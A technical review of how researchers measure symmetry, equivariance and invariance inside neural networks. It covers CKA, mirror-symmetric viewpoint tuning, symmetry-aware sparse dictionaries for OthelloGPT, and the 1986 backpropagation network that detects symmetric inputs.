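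**SEIS.** Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, wanted to distinguish a layer that has lost spatial information from one that has only rearranged it. Their method works as follows:

1. Write a layer's activations as a table with a row for every position and a column for every combination of image and channel. Make a second table for the transformed images.
2. Reduce each table to the combinations of positions that account for 99 percent of its variation.
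3. Find weighted combinations in the first table that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the second.
4. Average these correlations to get the equivariance score. For the invariance score, multiply each correlation by the similarity of the two sets of weights before averaging.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Lin, Farrahi and Cai tested classifiers with rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5 percent and size changes of up to 10 percent. The pattern across layers depended on the type of network:

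| Network | Equivariance from early to late layers | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | falls from 0.94 to 0.51 | low in the middle, 0.14 at the end |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.44, rising to 0.59, then 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |
| Mixer-B/16 (neither convolution nor attention) | rises from 0.36 to about 0.60 | 0.03, rising to 0.12, then 0.09 |

In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the equivariance and invariance scores settled within the first ten passes through the training data. Training on transformed copies of the photographs raised both scores in the deepest layers, equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41.

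SEIS has a serious weakness when the input is flipped. It compares each column of the first table with the same channel in the second. If one channel detects dog heads facing left and another detects heads facing right, flipping the photograph moves the activity from one channel to the other, so the columns no longer correspond. When Schlesinger and colleagues mixed channels using known, fully reversible rotations, SEIS scored the result as though the information had been destroyed.

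**Mutual information.** Schlesinger and colleagues' own measures do not assume which channels correspond. The first is normalised mutual information, which equals 1 exactly when the original and transformed activations determine each other. The relation can take any form, including squares and square roots, which a matrix cannot represent. A score of 1 is necessary for equivariance but does not prove it.

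The score was computed exactly for all 65,536 four-by-four images with black and white pixels. A filter that detects vertical edges scored 1 for a half turn, which reverses the sign of its output, and 0.195 for quarter turns. The method did not require the sign change to be specified.

The method fails when every image has a unique list of activations, because any pairing, even a shuffled one, then lets you look up one list from the other. In a real layer, almost every list is unique. With the unprocessed images, shuffled pairs scored the full 16 bits, the same as correct pairs. Getting a meaningful result required merging similar outputs.

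For real networks, the measure used is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares patterns of similarity between images. The similarity of two images is calculated by multiplying their activation lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The similarities for every pair of images form a matrix. CKA makes one matrix for the original images and one for the transformed images, adjusts both for the average activations, and measures how well they agree on a scale from 0 to 1.

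In the two-neuron example, the first and second rows have a similarity of 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. Their mirror images have a similarity of 1 × 2 + 3 × 0, which is also 2. Swapping neurons never changes these sums, so CKA is 1 when the neurons form exact mirrored pairs, even if we don't know which neurons are paired. CKA is also 1 whenever M is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves all lengths and angles.

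Pairs whose neurons differ in scale are an exception. If the second neuron's activation is 2v instead of v, flipping the row turns (u, 2v) into (v, 2u). A fitted matrix can map one to the other, but it isn't orthogonal, so CKA generally falls below 1. Such rescaling need not affect what the network computes, as the earlier discussion of ReLU showed.

CKA ranked the point-processing networks correctly. Its difference from 1 was zero for the equivariant network, 0.009 for one trained on rotated copies, 0.042 for one trained without them and 0.46 for the untrained one. Schlesinger and colleagues also measured CKA in each layer during training, on tasks that included recognising images, colouring them and predicting fluid flow. Augmentation brought the final layer's CKA closer to 1 on most tasks, but not on colouring.

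CKA can stay high when equivariance gets worse. Shrinking a layer's maps by discarding positions raised the true equivariance error by 62 percent, from 0.134 to 0.217, while CKA stayed at about 0.999. Shuffled pairs scored about 0.07, so the high CKA reflected a real correspondence.

### Stable predictions without structured features

A network can give consistent answers even though a fitted map explains little of what happens inside it. In a study from November 2026, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, compared three versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier. They rotated images by quarter turns, counted how often the predicted label stayed the same, and used a linear map to predict the rotated features from the originals:

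| Network | Predictions unchanged | Features explained by the map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 28% |
| Trained on rotated copies | 90% | 37% |
| Equivariant by construction | 69% | 96% |

Augmentation raised the share of stable predictions by 24 percentage points but the explained share by only 9 points. Hölzl and colleagues conclude that augmentation makes the network's behavior invariant without giving its features a corresponding structure.

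Predictions can stay stable while a layer's activations change unpredictably, because the label depends on only part of what the layer contains. For example, if a layer has ten features that vary equally, the classifier might use only three, which are invariant, while the other seven change unpredictably when the image turns. The predictions would be stable, but the best map would explain only 30 percent of the variation. A prediction can also stay the same when the scores behind it change, as long as the same label scores highest. Stable predictions with unpredictable activations therefore don't contradict Shahverdi and colleagues' theorem, which requires the outputs themselves to be exactly symmetric on every possible input.

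The 37 percent figure is ambiguous. Hölzl and colleagues describe it as the share of "feature transformation" explained, but elsewhere they refer to the share of feature variance, which can be very different. Suppose a rotation changes the features by only 4 percent of their total variance, and a map explains 37 percent of that change. The map then misses only about 2.5 percent of the total variance, and the layer is nearly invariant. Results for M = I and shuffled pairs would show which reading is right, but Hölzl and colleagues do not report them. For the equivariant network, a perfect map exists by construction, so the 4 percent left unexplained there probably comes from the measurement.

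That network shows the opposite gap, with highly structured features but predictions only slightly more stable than the ordinary network's. Its features come in four blocks, one for each orientation, which change places when the image turns. The final classifier gives each block its own weights, so changing the blocks' order can change the label. The separate weights help on images in their normal orientation, where replacing them with their average lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for networks trained from scratch.

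Stability does not guarantee accuracy either. Averaged over nine datasets, training on rotated copies lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 7.7 points, while the equivariant design raised it by 10.3. All these networks had also trained on left-right flipped images, but the stability test used only rotations, so it is unknown whether the gap is equally large for flips. The self-supervised networks that Bökman and Kahl tested similarly had fairly symmetric outputs but poorly matched filters.

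### Units that respond alike to left and right profiles

Mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning is a well-studied form of invariance in which neurons respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a head but differently to a frontal view. Many neurons in a face-processing region of the macaque brain respond this way. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers for this tuning in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*.

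The images were computer renderings of 225 three-dimensional objects, 25 in each of nine categories: faces, cars, boats, chairs, airplanes, animals, tools, fruits and flowers. Each object appeared in nine views, from left profile to right profile in steps of 22.5 degrees. Turning an object is different from flipping its picture, but if the object's left and right halves mirror each other, its left profile is the mirror image of its right profile.

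For each object and layer, the researchers measured how much the activations differed between each pair of views, as 1 minus their correlation. In a mirror-symmetric layer, the left profile differs from any other view as much as it does from that view's mirror image. Their index is the correlation between the table of differences and a copy with the column order reversed. They left out the frontal view because it is its own mirror image and would inflate the result. The index is high only if the layer distinguishes between views but not between mirrored ones. It is around zero for a layer that responds identically to all views.

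In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the index for faces, chairs, airplanes, animals and tools was below 0.1, and sometimes negative, in all the convolutional layers, then jumped to above 0.6 at the first fully connected layer. It stayed low for fruits and flowers, which have no clear left and right halves. The index did not jump in an untrained AlexNet. It also peaked at the fully connected or average-pooling layers in other convolutional networks, including ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but a vision transformer showed no comparable pattern.

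Farzmahdi and colleagues attribute the jump to equivariance followed by pooling. Training makes the last convolutional layer roughly equivariant, meaning that flipping an image flips each channel's map. The next layer then combines activations from all positions, which removes the difference between a map and its mirror image.

For example, suppose a channel that detects noses gives (0, 0, 3, 1) for one profile, (1, 3, 0, 0) for the other and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the frontal view. The average over positions is 1 for both profiles and 0.5 for the frontal view, so it still depends on the view but doesn't distinguish the two profiles. When the researchers replaced the first fully connected layer with an average over positions, the index hardly changed, so the tuning does not require specially arranged weights in that layer.

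Averaging works this way only if each channel is its own mirrored partner, because flipping the input swaps the averages of two channels that are paired with each other. Farzmahdi and colleagues measured equivariance by comparing each channel's map for the flipped image with a flipped copy of the same channel's map for the original image, so their measure would not detect such a pair.

By this measure, equivariance under left-right flips rose with depth through AlexNet's convolutional layers for both the rendered objects and ordinary photographs. It was lower for up-down flips and lower still for quarter turns. Part of this ranking came from the images, because up-down flips also scored higher than quarter turns in an untrained network. With random noise as input, the untrained network scored zero for all three, while the trained one still scored slightly higher for left-right flips.

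**The effect of the labels.** To find out which aspect of training matters, the researchers trained the same small network on four datasets and then tested it on the rendered faces:

| Training images | Labels | Mirror tuning for faces |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | ten categories | considerable |
| House-number digits | ten digits | very low |
| Digits, half of them flipped | a flipped digit keeps its label | considerable |
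| Digits, half of them flipped | flipped digits get ten new labels | low |

The last two networks trained on the same images, so the difference must come from the labels. Training a network to give mirror images the same label was enough to produce the tuning, even for faces, which did not appear in the digit photographs. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between trained and untrained networks, which differ in many ways.

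Similar responses to two mirror-image profiles may only reflect simple properties that the images share, such as brightness and contrast. Revsine and colleagues (2024) built a model that processed only such properties and found that it could account for apparent mirror-symmetric tuning in human brain scans. Farzmahdi and colleagues equalised the average brightness and contrast of the objects in their images. They also repeated the analysis with a measure that ignores overall response strength and found the same trends.

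Equalising averages doesn't remove every simple cue, since mirror images also have the same outline size and amount of vertical edge. Simple cues do seem to explain the results for cars and boats. Their index was high from the first convolutional layer onwards, even without training, and Farzmahdi and colleagues accept in their reply to reviewers that low-level features may be responsible. A car's side view is also nearly symmetric, because its front and back are alike. Simple cues are a much less convincing explanation for faces, where the tuning appeared only after training and disappeared when the labels of the flipped digits changed.

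The tuning depends more on small details than on the object as a whole. The researchers found the quarter of the pixels that mattered most to the tuned units. The tuning remained when they showed only those pixels, and largely remained when they also scattered the pieces around the image. It disappeared when they greyed out those pixels instead. So these units don't need to recognise the arrangement of a face to treat its two profiles alike.

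A network can have a low index without distinguishing left from right, because the index can only detect mirror symmetry in a layer that distinguishes views. VGGFace, a network trained to identify people, had a low index for faces. It distinguished people more and views less than a similar network trained on ImageNet. The average difference between two views of the same face was 0.70 in VGGFace and 0.93 in the ImageNet network. The average difference between different faces in the same view was 0.84 in VGGFace and 0.58 in the ImageNet network.

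### When similarity matrices mislead

Both CKA and the viewpoint index rely on similarities between activation lists. Researchers often compare two networks using matrices of such similarities, assuming that different matrices mean the networks represent the input differently. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that symmetry can make this assumption fail.

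The simplest example has four neurons that respond to a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's activation is the ReLU of the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle gives an equally good network, because the circle has no special starting point. A later layer can recover the input perfectly both before and after the rotation.

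If inputs lie at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and the neurons prefer exactly these directions, each input activates one neuron with strength 1, and the similarity between different inputs is 0. If the preferred directions are turned by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons, each with strength 0.71. Neighbouring inputs then share one active neuron, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. The two networks are equally useful, but the inputs look entirely separate in one similarity matrix and overlapping in the other.

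Transforming the input leaves the matrix unchanged only if it multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which is also the condition that lets CKA detect equivariance. A change in the matrix is therefore informative when you test one network on original and transformed inputs, but misleading when you want to know whether two networks do the same job.

The effect also appeared in 1,000 small networks that Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten character. The similarity between two nearby rotations correlated with where the neurons' preferred angles fell (0.76), but the accuracy of the reproduction did not (0.03). The CKA between two networks was lower the further apart their preferred angles were, with a correlation of −0.91.

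Adding neurons can reduce the variation in similarity. With n evenly spaced neurons, where n is a multiple of four and each responds to half the circle, the similarity varies by at most (2/n) tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four neurons and about 0.1 for eight. But in one experiment, 15 neurons gradually lined up in four directions during training, and the large variation returned.

Such differences can have causes other than the symmetry of the input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that ReLU networks computing the same function can have very different similarity matrices, and that the range of possible matrices grows with the number of neurons, up to a maximum. If the test inputs are linearly independent, the correlation between a network's matrix and any chosen reference can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1, whatever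 function the network computes.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth studied rotations, but their argument covers any symmetry, including a flip. Suppose one network has the single neuron ReLU(x1) and another has ReLU(x4), so the networks are mirror images of each other. The activations for the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) have a similarity of 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. Correcting for an unknown rotation is difficult, but a flip leaves only two possibilities, so a tester can also run the second network on the mirrored rows. The similarity is then 1, which matches the first network.

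## Finding families of symmetric features with sparse dictionaries

A fitted map can show that a layer responds predictably to a flip, but not which features the layer contains or which of them are mirror images of each other. Inspecting neurons one at a time, as Olah and colleagues did in InceptionV1, can show this only if each feature has its own neuron. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) explains that researchers have moved away from single neurons because networks seem to store more features than they have neurons. They do this by representing each feature with a combination of neurons, which is called superposition.

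For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three features as these directions:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| S, a symmetric pattern | (1, 0) |
| L, a pattern facing left | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| R, the same pattern facing right | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Mirroring the input swaps L and R. The first neuron's activation stays the same and the second's changes sign, so the two neurons are not mirror counterparts. A tester who compared neurons would miss that L and R are a mirrored pair.

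This may explain some of the gaps in the families that Olah and colleagues found. Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find many more curve detectors in InceptionV1.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without knowing them in advance. From a layer's activations h, it computes a list of strengths f and a reconstruction ĥ:

f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

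ĥ = f1d1 + f2d2 + … + fmdm + b

The directions d1 to dm are the entries of the dictionary, and each has length 1. Training adjusts them, along with W, b and c, to minimise the average of

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + … + fm).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much it counts. (Without the fixed length, the autoencoder could dodge the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.)

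In the example, S + L + R = 0, so the activations for L alone can also be written as S + 2L + R. Both reconstructions are exact, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the first has the lower penalty. Some newer autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

This loss doesn't relate L to R, so an ordinary dictionary stores them as two unrelated entries. Under the eight symmetries of a square board, a single feature can take up eight entries. A dictionary with 8,192 entries would then have room for only 1,024 different features if none of them were symmetric. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) argues that changing the dictionary's size doesn't solve the problem. With only one entry per feature, the entries don't line up with the true features, and with one per orientation, many entries point in similar directions and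 are hard to interpret.

### Group crosscoders: one block per transformation

Gorton's group crosscoder keeps the separate entries but makes it possible to see which ones belong together. It works as follows:

1. Make every transformed version of an image. Gorton used 32: 16 rotations, each with and without a reflection.
2. Record the layer's activations at one point in the original image and at the corresponding point in each version.
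3. Train a dictionary that receives only the activations for the original image and has to predict all 32 lists.

Each entry is therefore a list of 32 blocks. The block for transformation g describes the activations the feature produces after the image undergoes g. The loss is the sum of the squared errors over all versions of the image, plus a sparsity penalty.

With only the flip, each entry has two blocks. In the two-neuron example, the entries would be:

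| Entry | Block for the original | Block for the flipped image |
|---|---|---|
| S | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| L | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| R | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, 0.87) |

Comparing the blocks within an entry, usually by cosine similarity, shows whether the feature is symmetric. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It is 1 for the two blocks of S, which is its own mirror image, and −0.5 for the two blocks of L.

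Comparing different entries reveals the families. Swapping the two blocks of R gives exactly the entry for L, so they are a mirrored pair. With 32 transformations, Gorton tries all 32 rearrangements of the blocks and keeps the highest similarity between the two entries.

Gorton applied this to mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, using ImageNet photographs. The blocks for a curve feature matched only after a full turn, while those for a line feature also matched after a half turn. This is expected, because a line looks the same upside down and a curve doesn't. The crosscoder had no information about which features were curves and which were lines, so the result is a good check that the blocks mean what they should. But Gorton shows the comparison for only three features, chosen for their decreasing curvature.

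The entries also formed clusters that largely matched the families known from earlier work and looked more distinct than the clusters from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Part of this difference may come from how Gorton compared entries. The crosscoder's map used the highest similarity over all 32 rearrangements, which brings rotated copies together, while the ordinary autoencoder's map used plain cosine similarity.

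### Equivariant sparse autoencoders: one dictionary and a matrix

Erdogan and Lucic try to avoid the extra entries altogether. If a matrix M describes how a transformation g changes the activations, then, leaving out the constant b,

h(gx) ≈ Mh(x) ≈ f1Md1 + f2Md2 + … + fmMdm.

The strengths stay the same and only the directions change. In the two-neuron example, M keeps the first activation and reverses the sign of the second. The dictionary then needs only S and L, because ML = R.

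The method has four steps:

1. Choose one version of each input as the standard version.
2. Train the autoencoder to produce the same strengths for every version of an input. One way is to give it the activations for a transformed version and have it reconstruct those for the standard version.
3. Separately, fit M to the change in activations caused by a quarter turn. If the group includes flips, fit a second matrix for the flip.
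4. To reconstruct the activations for a transformed input, reconstruct those for the standard version and apply the matrices.

This removes only the orientation of the whole input. If a photograph contains one dog facing left and another facing right, so does its standard version, and the dictionary still needs an entry for each direction. Step 4 also requires knowing how the input differs from its standard version. This is easy with artificial images but not with ordinary photographs, where neither a picture nor its mirror image is obviously the standard one.

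The main test used artificial images with one of eight shapes in each quadrant. For quarter turns, the fitted M reached an R² of 0.987, where 1 is a perfect prediction. As a control, replacing M with the identity matrix gave an R² of 0.05 for one network and 0.49 for another. Later tests added flips and a vision transformer trained on photographs, and the fitted matrices explained more than 97 percent of the variance for all three networks.

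These fits are much better than those Hölzl and colleagues reported for ConvNeXt networks without built-in symmetry. A likely reason is that the images here contain a few shapes in fixed positions, which give a linear map far less to predict than photographs do.

Erdogan and Lucic used 180 yes-or-no tasks to test whether the features were useful. Eight tasks were to determine whether a given shape was present, 28 whether it was present in a given orientation, 32 whether it was in a given quadrant, and 112 whether it was in a given orientation and quadrant. For each task, they picked the dictionary entries that best separated the two answers, reconstructed the activations from those entries alone, and trained a classifier on the reconstructions.

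The table shows F1 scores for quarter turns and flips with 16 entries per task, averaged over the three networks. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Ordinary dictionary | Ordinary, four times as large | Equivariant dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Shape and orientation | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
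| Shape and quadrant | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The equivariant dictionary has a large advantage only when the task involves orientation. Some of that advantage may come from step 4, because applying the right matrices puts the image's known orientation back into the reconstruction, while the ordinary dictionaries have to preserve that information themselves. The larger ordinary dictionary also has only four times as many entries, although there are eight transformations, so it can't store every orientation of every feature.

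Equivariant dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic also saw this in a toy model with known features, where the equivariant dictionaries nevertheless identified the features better once there were many of them. Their explanation is that ordinary dictionaries reduce the error with entries that help to reconstruct unrelated inputs but don't match any true feature. If so, reconstruction error is a poor way to choose a dictionary for symmetric data. (Classifiers trained directly on the network's activations often did better than those trained on any of the dictionaries.)

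A more basic limitation for testing is that the equivariant dictionary assumes every feature has a transformed counterpart. Finding L in the dictionary and computing R from it is therefore not evidence that the network contains R. The evidence comes from how well M fits. A group crosscoder does not make this assumption, because training can set each block freely.

### What dictionaries find in Othello models

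Board games are useful for testing dictionaries because the true state of the board is known. Most of the work uses OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million random games to predict legal moves. Its only input is the list of moves, without the board state.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on this model and as many on a similar chess model. They scored them in two ways. Coverage takes each fact about the board, such as "this square holds an opponent's disc", finds the single entry that detects it best, and averages the F1 scores of these entries. Reconstruction rebuilds the whole board from every entry that indicates some fact with at least 95 percent precision. The best scores for Othello were:

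| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations with the correct answers supplied. Such probes can read almost the whole board from the layer. The dictionary's entries also contain most of the board, but often not as one entry per square. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many entries respond to a combination of pieces.

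The 0.52 may be misleadingly low. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the scoring method divides by 192 facts even though it leaves out the 64 about empty squares, so a perfect dictionary would score only 0.667. If the 0.52 was calculated this way, the average over the 128 scored facts is 0.78. The probes' 0.99 is above 0.667, so it can't have the same ceiling, and the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

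*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lists entries for particular squares, including entries for the current move, a player's own piece, an opponent's piece, an empty square and a legal move. It reports finding every type of feature known from earlier work. But one example is enough to count a type as found, so this result doesn't show that the dictionary has an entry for every corresponding square, as a complete set would require.

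Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used a six-by-six Othello board and tried to describe each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary with a simple rule. Rules described 35.8 percent of the entries almost perfectly in the first layer, but only 6.8 percent in the last. Many entries were duplicates. The 617 that Zhang analysed in the first layer had only 312 different rules.

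None of these four studies tested whether the recovered features form complete sets under the board's symmetries. The closest result is an entry in Karvonen and colleagues' chess dictionary that responds to a knight on e2 when Black is to move and on e7 when White is to move. They suggest it means "opponent's knight one square from the opponent's back rank". If so, this single entry covers both the original and the player-swapped case, and anyone looking for a separate counterpart would wrongly conclude that one was missing. They identified the entry from the games that activated it most, so the interpretation is tentative.

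### How to count complete sets

The first step is to choose the right symmetries. For OthelloGPT, only four of the square board's eight symmetries turn legal games into legal games: leaving the board alone, the half turn, and the reflections across the two long diagonals. The left-right flip, the up-down flip, and the quarter turns change Othello's starting position, so applying them to a list of moves does not give a legal game from the normal start.

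One of Zhang's examples shows what a complete set looks like. Zhang numbers the squares from 0 to 35:

```
 0  1  2  3  4  5
 6  7  8  9 10 11
12 13 14 15 16 17
18 19 20 21 22 23
24 25 26 27 28 29
30 31 32 33 34 35
```

The example comes from a transcoder, a related kind of dictionary that predicts the output of part of a layer from its input. The entry is active as long as nobody has played on square 22 or 27, which are two of the four possible opening moves. The reflection across the diagonal from 0 to 35 swaps these squares, so the entry is its own partner under that reflection. The half turn moves them to 13 and 8, the other two opening moves. The complete set therefore has two members. Zhang did not look for the second, which should be active as long as nobody has played on 8 or 13.

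A full count would go like this:

1. Take a collection of games and write out all four versions of each.
2. Run the model on every version and record the strength of each dictionary entry after each move.
3. Merge entries that always respond alike, so that duplicates don't count twice.
4. For each entry and each transformation, find the entry whose strengths on the transformed games best match the first one's strengths on the originals. It may be the same entry.
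5. Count a set as complete if every match passes a threshold, such as a correlation of 0.9, and the reverse transformation leads back to the first entry.
6. Repeat the count with the transformed games shuffled, and with a network that has random weights.

Using all four versions also corrects for uneven data. Cao and colleagues found that one of the four opening moves accounts for only 10.78 percent of the games in a widely used Othello collection, although each would account for 25 percent if the data were symmetric. The collection is in alphabetical order, and a limit on file size cut off part of that opening. Cao and colleagues warn that this imbalance can make scores for individual squares asymmetric even if the model is perfectly symmetric.

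A cruder count needs only the coverage scores. On the standard board, there are 128 facts of the form "this square holds my disc" or "this square holds an opponent's disc". The four symmetries group them into 24 sets of four and 16 sets of two. If a dictionary detected half of the facts at random, we would expect it to complete 24 × (½)⁴ + 16 × (½)², or 5.5, of the 40 sets. A much higher number would suggest that the dictionary tends to detect partners together. It wouldn't prove that the model uses the symmetry, because partner squares are equally far from the edge and may be equally easy to detect for that reason.

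### When the dictionary is missing a twin

If a dictionary has an entry for one square but not for its partner, the network may still represent both. In OthelloGPT it almost certainly does, since probes can read nearly every square. The choice of dictionary also matters a lot. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on the same layer, with similar numbers of active entries, and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94.

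The sparsity penalty can remove one feature of a mirror-image pair. Suppose a feature has strength a in the activations and doesn't overlap with any other. The autoencoder's value for that feature, f, minimises (a − f)² + λf, so f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a left-facing feature of strength 2 has f = 1.5, but its right-facing twin of strength 0.4 has f = 0 and disappears from the dictionary. The network can still treat the two alike if its next layer gives the weaker feature five times as much weight.

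A dictionary might also combine some features but not their mirror images. For example, it might store "discs on A and B" as one entry but store discs on the two mirrored squares as separate entries. Both descriptions can reconstruct the activations well, but the combined entry has no twin. Retraining the dictionary from a different random start can help identify such cases, because an accidental gap is unlikely to appear in the same place every time.

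A more direct check uses the matrix M from the equivariant method to compute Md, where d is the direction of an entry whose twin is missing, and tests whether activity along Md detects the transformed feature. If it does, the twin is in the network and the dictionary missed it. If neither Md nor a trained probe detects the transformed feature, the network probably has no linear representation of it.

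The tester can then check whether the network uses the twin. In one six-by-six game, Zhang switched off an entry that is active until somebody plays on square 16. The model's probability for that move fell by more than 90 percent at each of the 14 steps where it was legal. A half turn takes square 16 to square 19, so removing the activity along Md in the rotated game should reduce the probability of a move to 19 by about as much.

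## Testing whether a network can detect that an input is symmetric

A network can treat mirror images alike without being able to detect whether a single input is symmetric, as the four-pixel sum in the introduction shows. To test for this ability, a tester presents one input at a time, and the network classifies it as "symmetric" or "not symmetric".

A network can't detect symmetry just by comparing a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold. For a row of two pixels, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, the weighted sum is w1x1 + w2x2. The sums for the symmetric rows, (0, 0) and (1, 1), add up to w1 + w2, and so do the sums for the asymmetric rows, (0, 1) and (1, 0). If both symmetric rows were above the threshold and both asymmetric rows below it, the first total would be larger than the second, but the two are equal. The network therefore needs a hidden layer between input and output.

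### The six-input network of 1986

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used this task to demonstrate backpropagation, the method that most neural networks still use to work out how each weight should change. Their network had six inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden neurons and one output neuron that should be on only for symmetric rows. Training started from small random weights and went through all 64 possible rows 1,425 times. The hidden neurons ended up with these weights:

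| Neuron | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

In neurons A and B, mirrored inputs have weights of equal size and opposite sign. Both neurons also have a negative bias, so they are off when their weighted sum is zero. The output neuron has a positive bias, which keeps it on unless A or B turns it off.

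For the symmetric row (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1), neuron A receives

14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0.

B also receives 0. Both stay off, and the output is on.

Now change the fourth input to 0. For the row (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1), A receives

14.2 + 7.2 − 14.2 = 7.2,

so it comes on and turns the output off. B receives −7.1 and stays off. For the mirror image of this row, (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1), A receives −7.2 and B receives 7.1, so the two neurons swap roles. Apart from rounding, B's weights are A's weights in reverse order, which makes A and B a mirrored pair. The network needs both because a negative sum leaves a neuron off, just as it would if the row were symmetric.

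The weights 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2 are close to the ratio 1:2:4. The ratio matters because, with some other ratios, the weighted sum of an asymmetric row can be zero. If the weights were all the same size, (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), the asymmetric row (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) would give 1 − 1 = 0, and the network would classify it as symmetric. The ratio 1:2:3 fails too, because the largest weight on one side can cancel the two smaller ones on the other.

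With 1:2:4, each weight is larger than all the smaller ones together. Let d1 = x1 − x6, d2 = x2 − x5 and d3 = x3 − x4, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. The sum for A is then

14.2d1 − 3.6d2 + 7.2d3.

If the outer pair differs, the other two terms can cancel at most 10.8 of the 14.2. If the outer pair matches but the inner pair differs, the remaining term can cancel at most 3.6 of the 7.2. If only x2 and x5 differ, the sum is 3.6 or −3.6. Every asymmetric row therefore gives a sum with a magnitude of at least 3.4, so only symmetric rows give 0.

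The same ratio appeared in a second network, where Rumelhart and colleagues obtained weights of about 3.2, 6.3 and 12.6. Their book chapter *Learning Internal Representations* reports that, to their surprise, two hidden neurons were enough for every row length they tried.

The solution doesn't carry over well to photographs. The weights have to double with each extra pair of inputs, so in a row of 20 inputs the largest would be 512 times the smallest. It also relies on every input being 0 or 1. If shades of grey are allowed, the asymmetric row (0, 1, ½, 0, 0, 0) gives −1 + 2 × ½ = 0 with these weights. A network can avoid this by using two hidden neurons for each pair of pixels to compute the size of the difference between them.

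The experiment shows that a network can represent the rule and learn it through training. It can't show whether the network would generalise, because the training data included every possible row. Accuracy would also be a poor measure here, because a network that always answered "not symmetric" would be right on 56 of the 64 rows, or 87.5 percent.

### Unseen shapes and sizes

A network can't be trained on every possible image, so a tester can always try new ones. The result depends heavily on how the new images differ from the training images. Yan and Zhou (2017), in *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?*, took Inception-v3, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on 8,000 drawings of random polygons, half of them symmetric. It then correctly classified 99.9 percent of new drawings of the same kind.

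Next, the researchers reversed the correct answers by making small changes to the training images. They erased part of one half of each symmetric image, and copied one half of each asymmetric image onto the other. Accuracy fell to 81.3 percent. The network still recognized every symmetric image, but it also labeled about 37 percent of the asymmetric ones as symmetric.

Yan and Zhou added the altered images to the training set, trained a new network and tested it on images with new kinds of alterations, such as an extra shape on one side. They repeated this for a third round. For a fourth network, they also added images made only of triangles, squares and discs.

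| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | first alterations | 81.3% |
| 16,000 | second alterations | 90.9% |
| 32,000 | third alterations | 98.4% |
| 40,000 | third alterations | 99.6% |

They conclude that the network approximates symmetry statistically without grasping the concept. People did learn faster, with 12 of 15 volunteers working out the rule from at most 64 examples. But the fourth network learned something much more general than the look of its training images, since it made no errors on 8,000 images built from shapes that were not in its training data. Its remaining errors on the altered images involved fine details, and some volunteers also missed small asymmetries when they worked quickly.

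A harder version of the task showed several objects in each image and asked whether all of them were symmetric. With objects slightly larger than those in training, accuracy was 97.5 percent. With new shapes it was 56.6 percent, close to guessing. (Yan and Zhou also report 98.39 percent for familiar shapes and sizes, but all three figures in that row are identical to a row of results for the first task, so this may be a copying error.)

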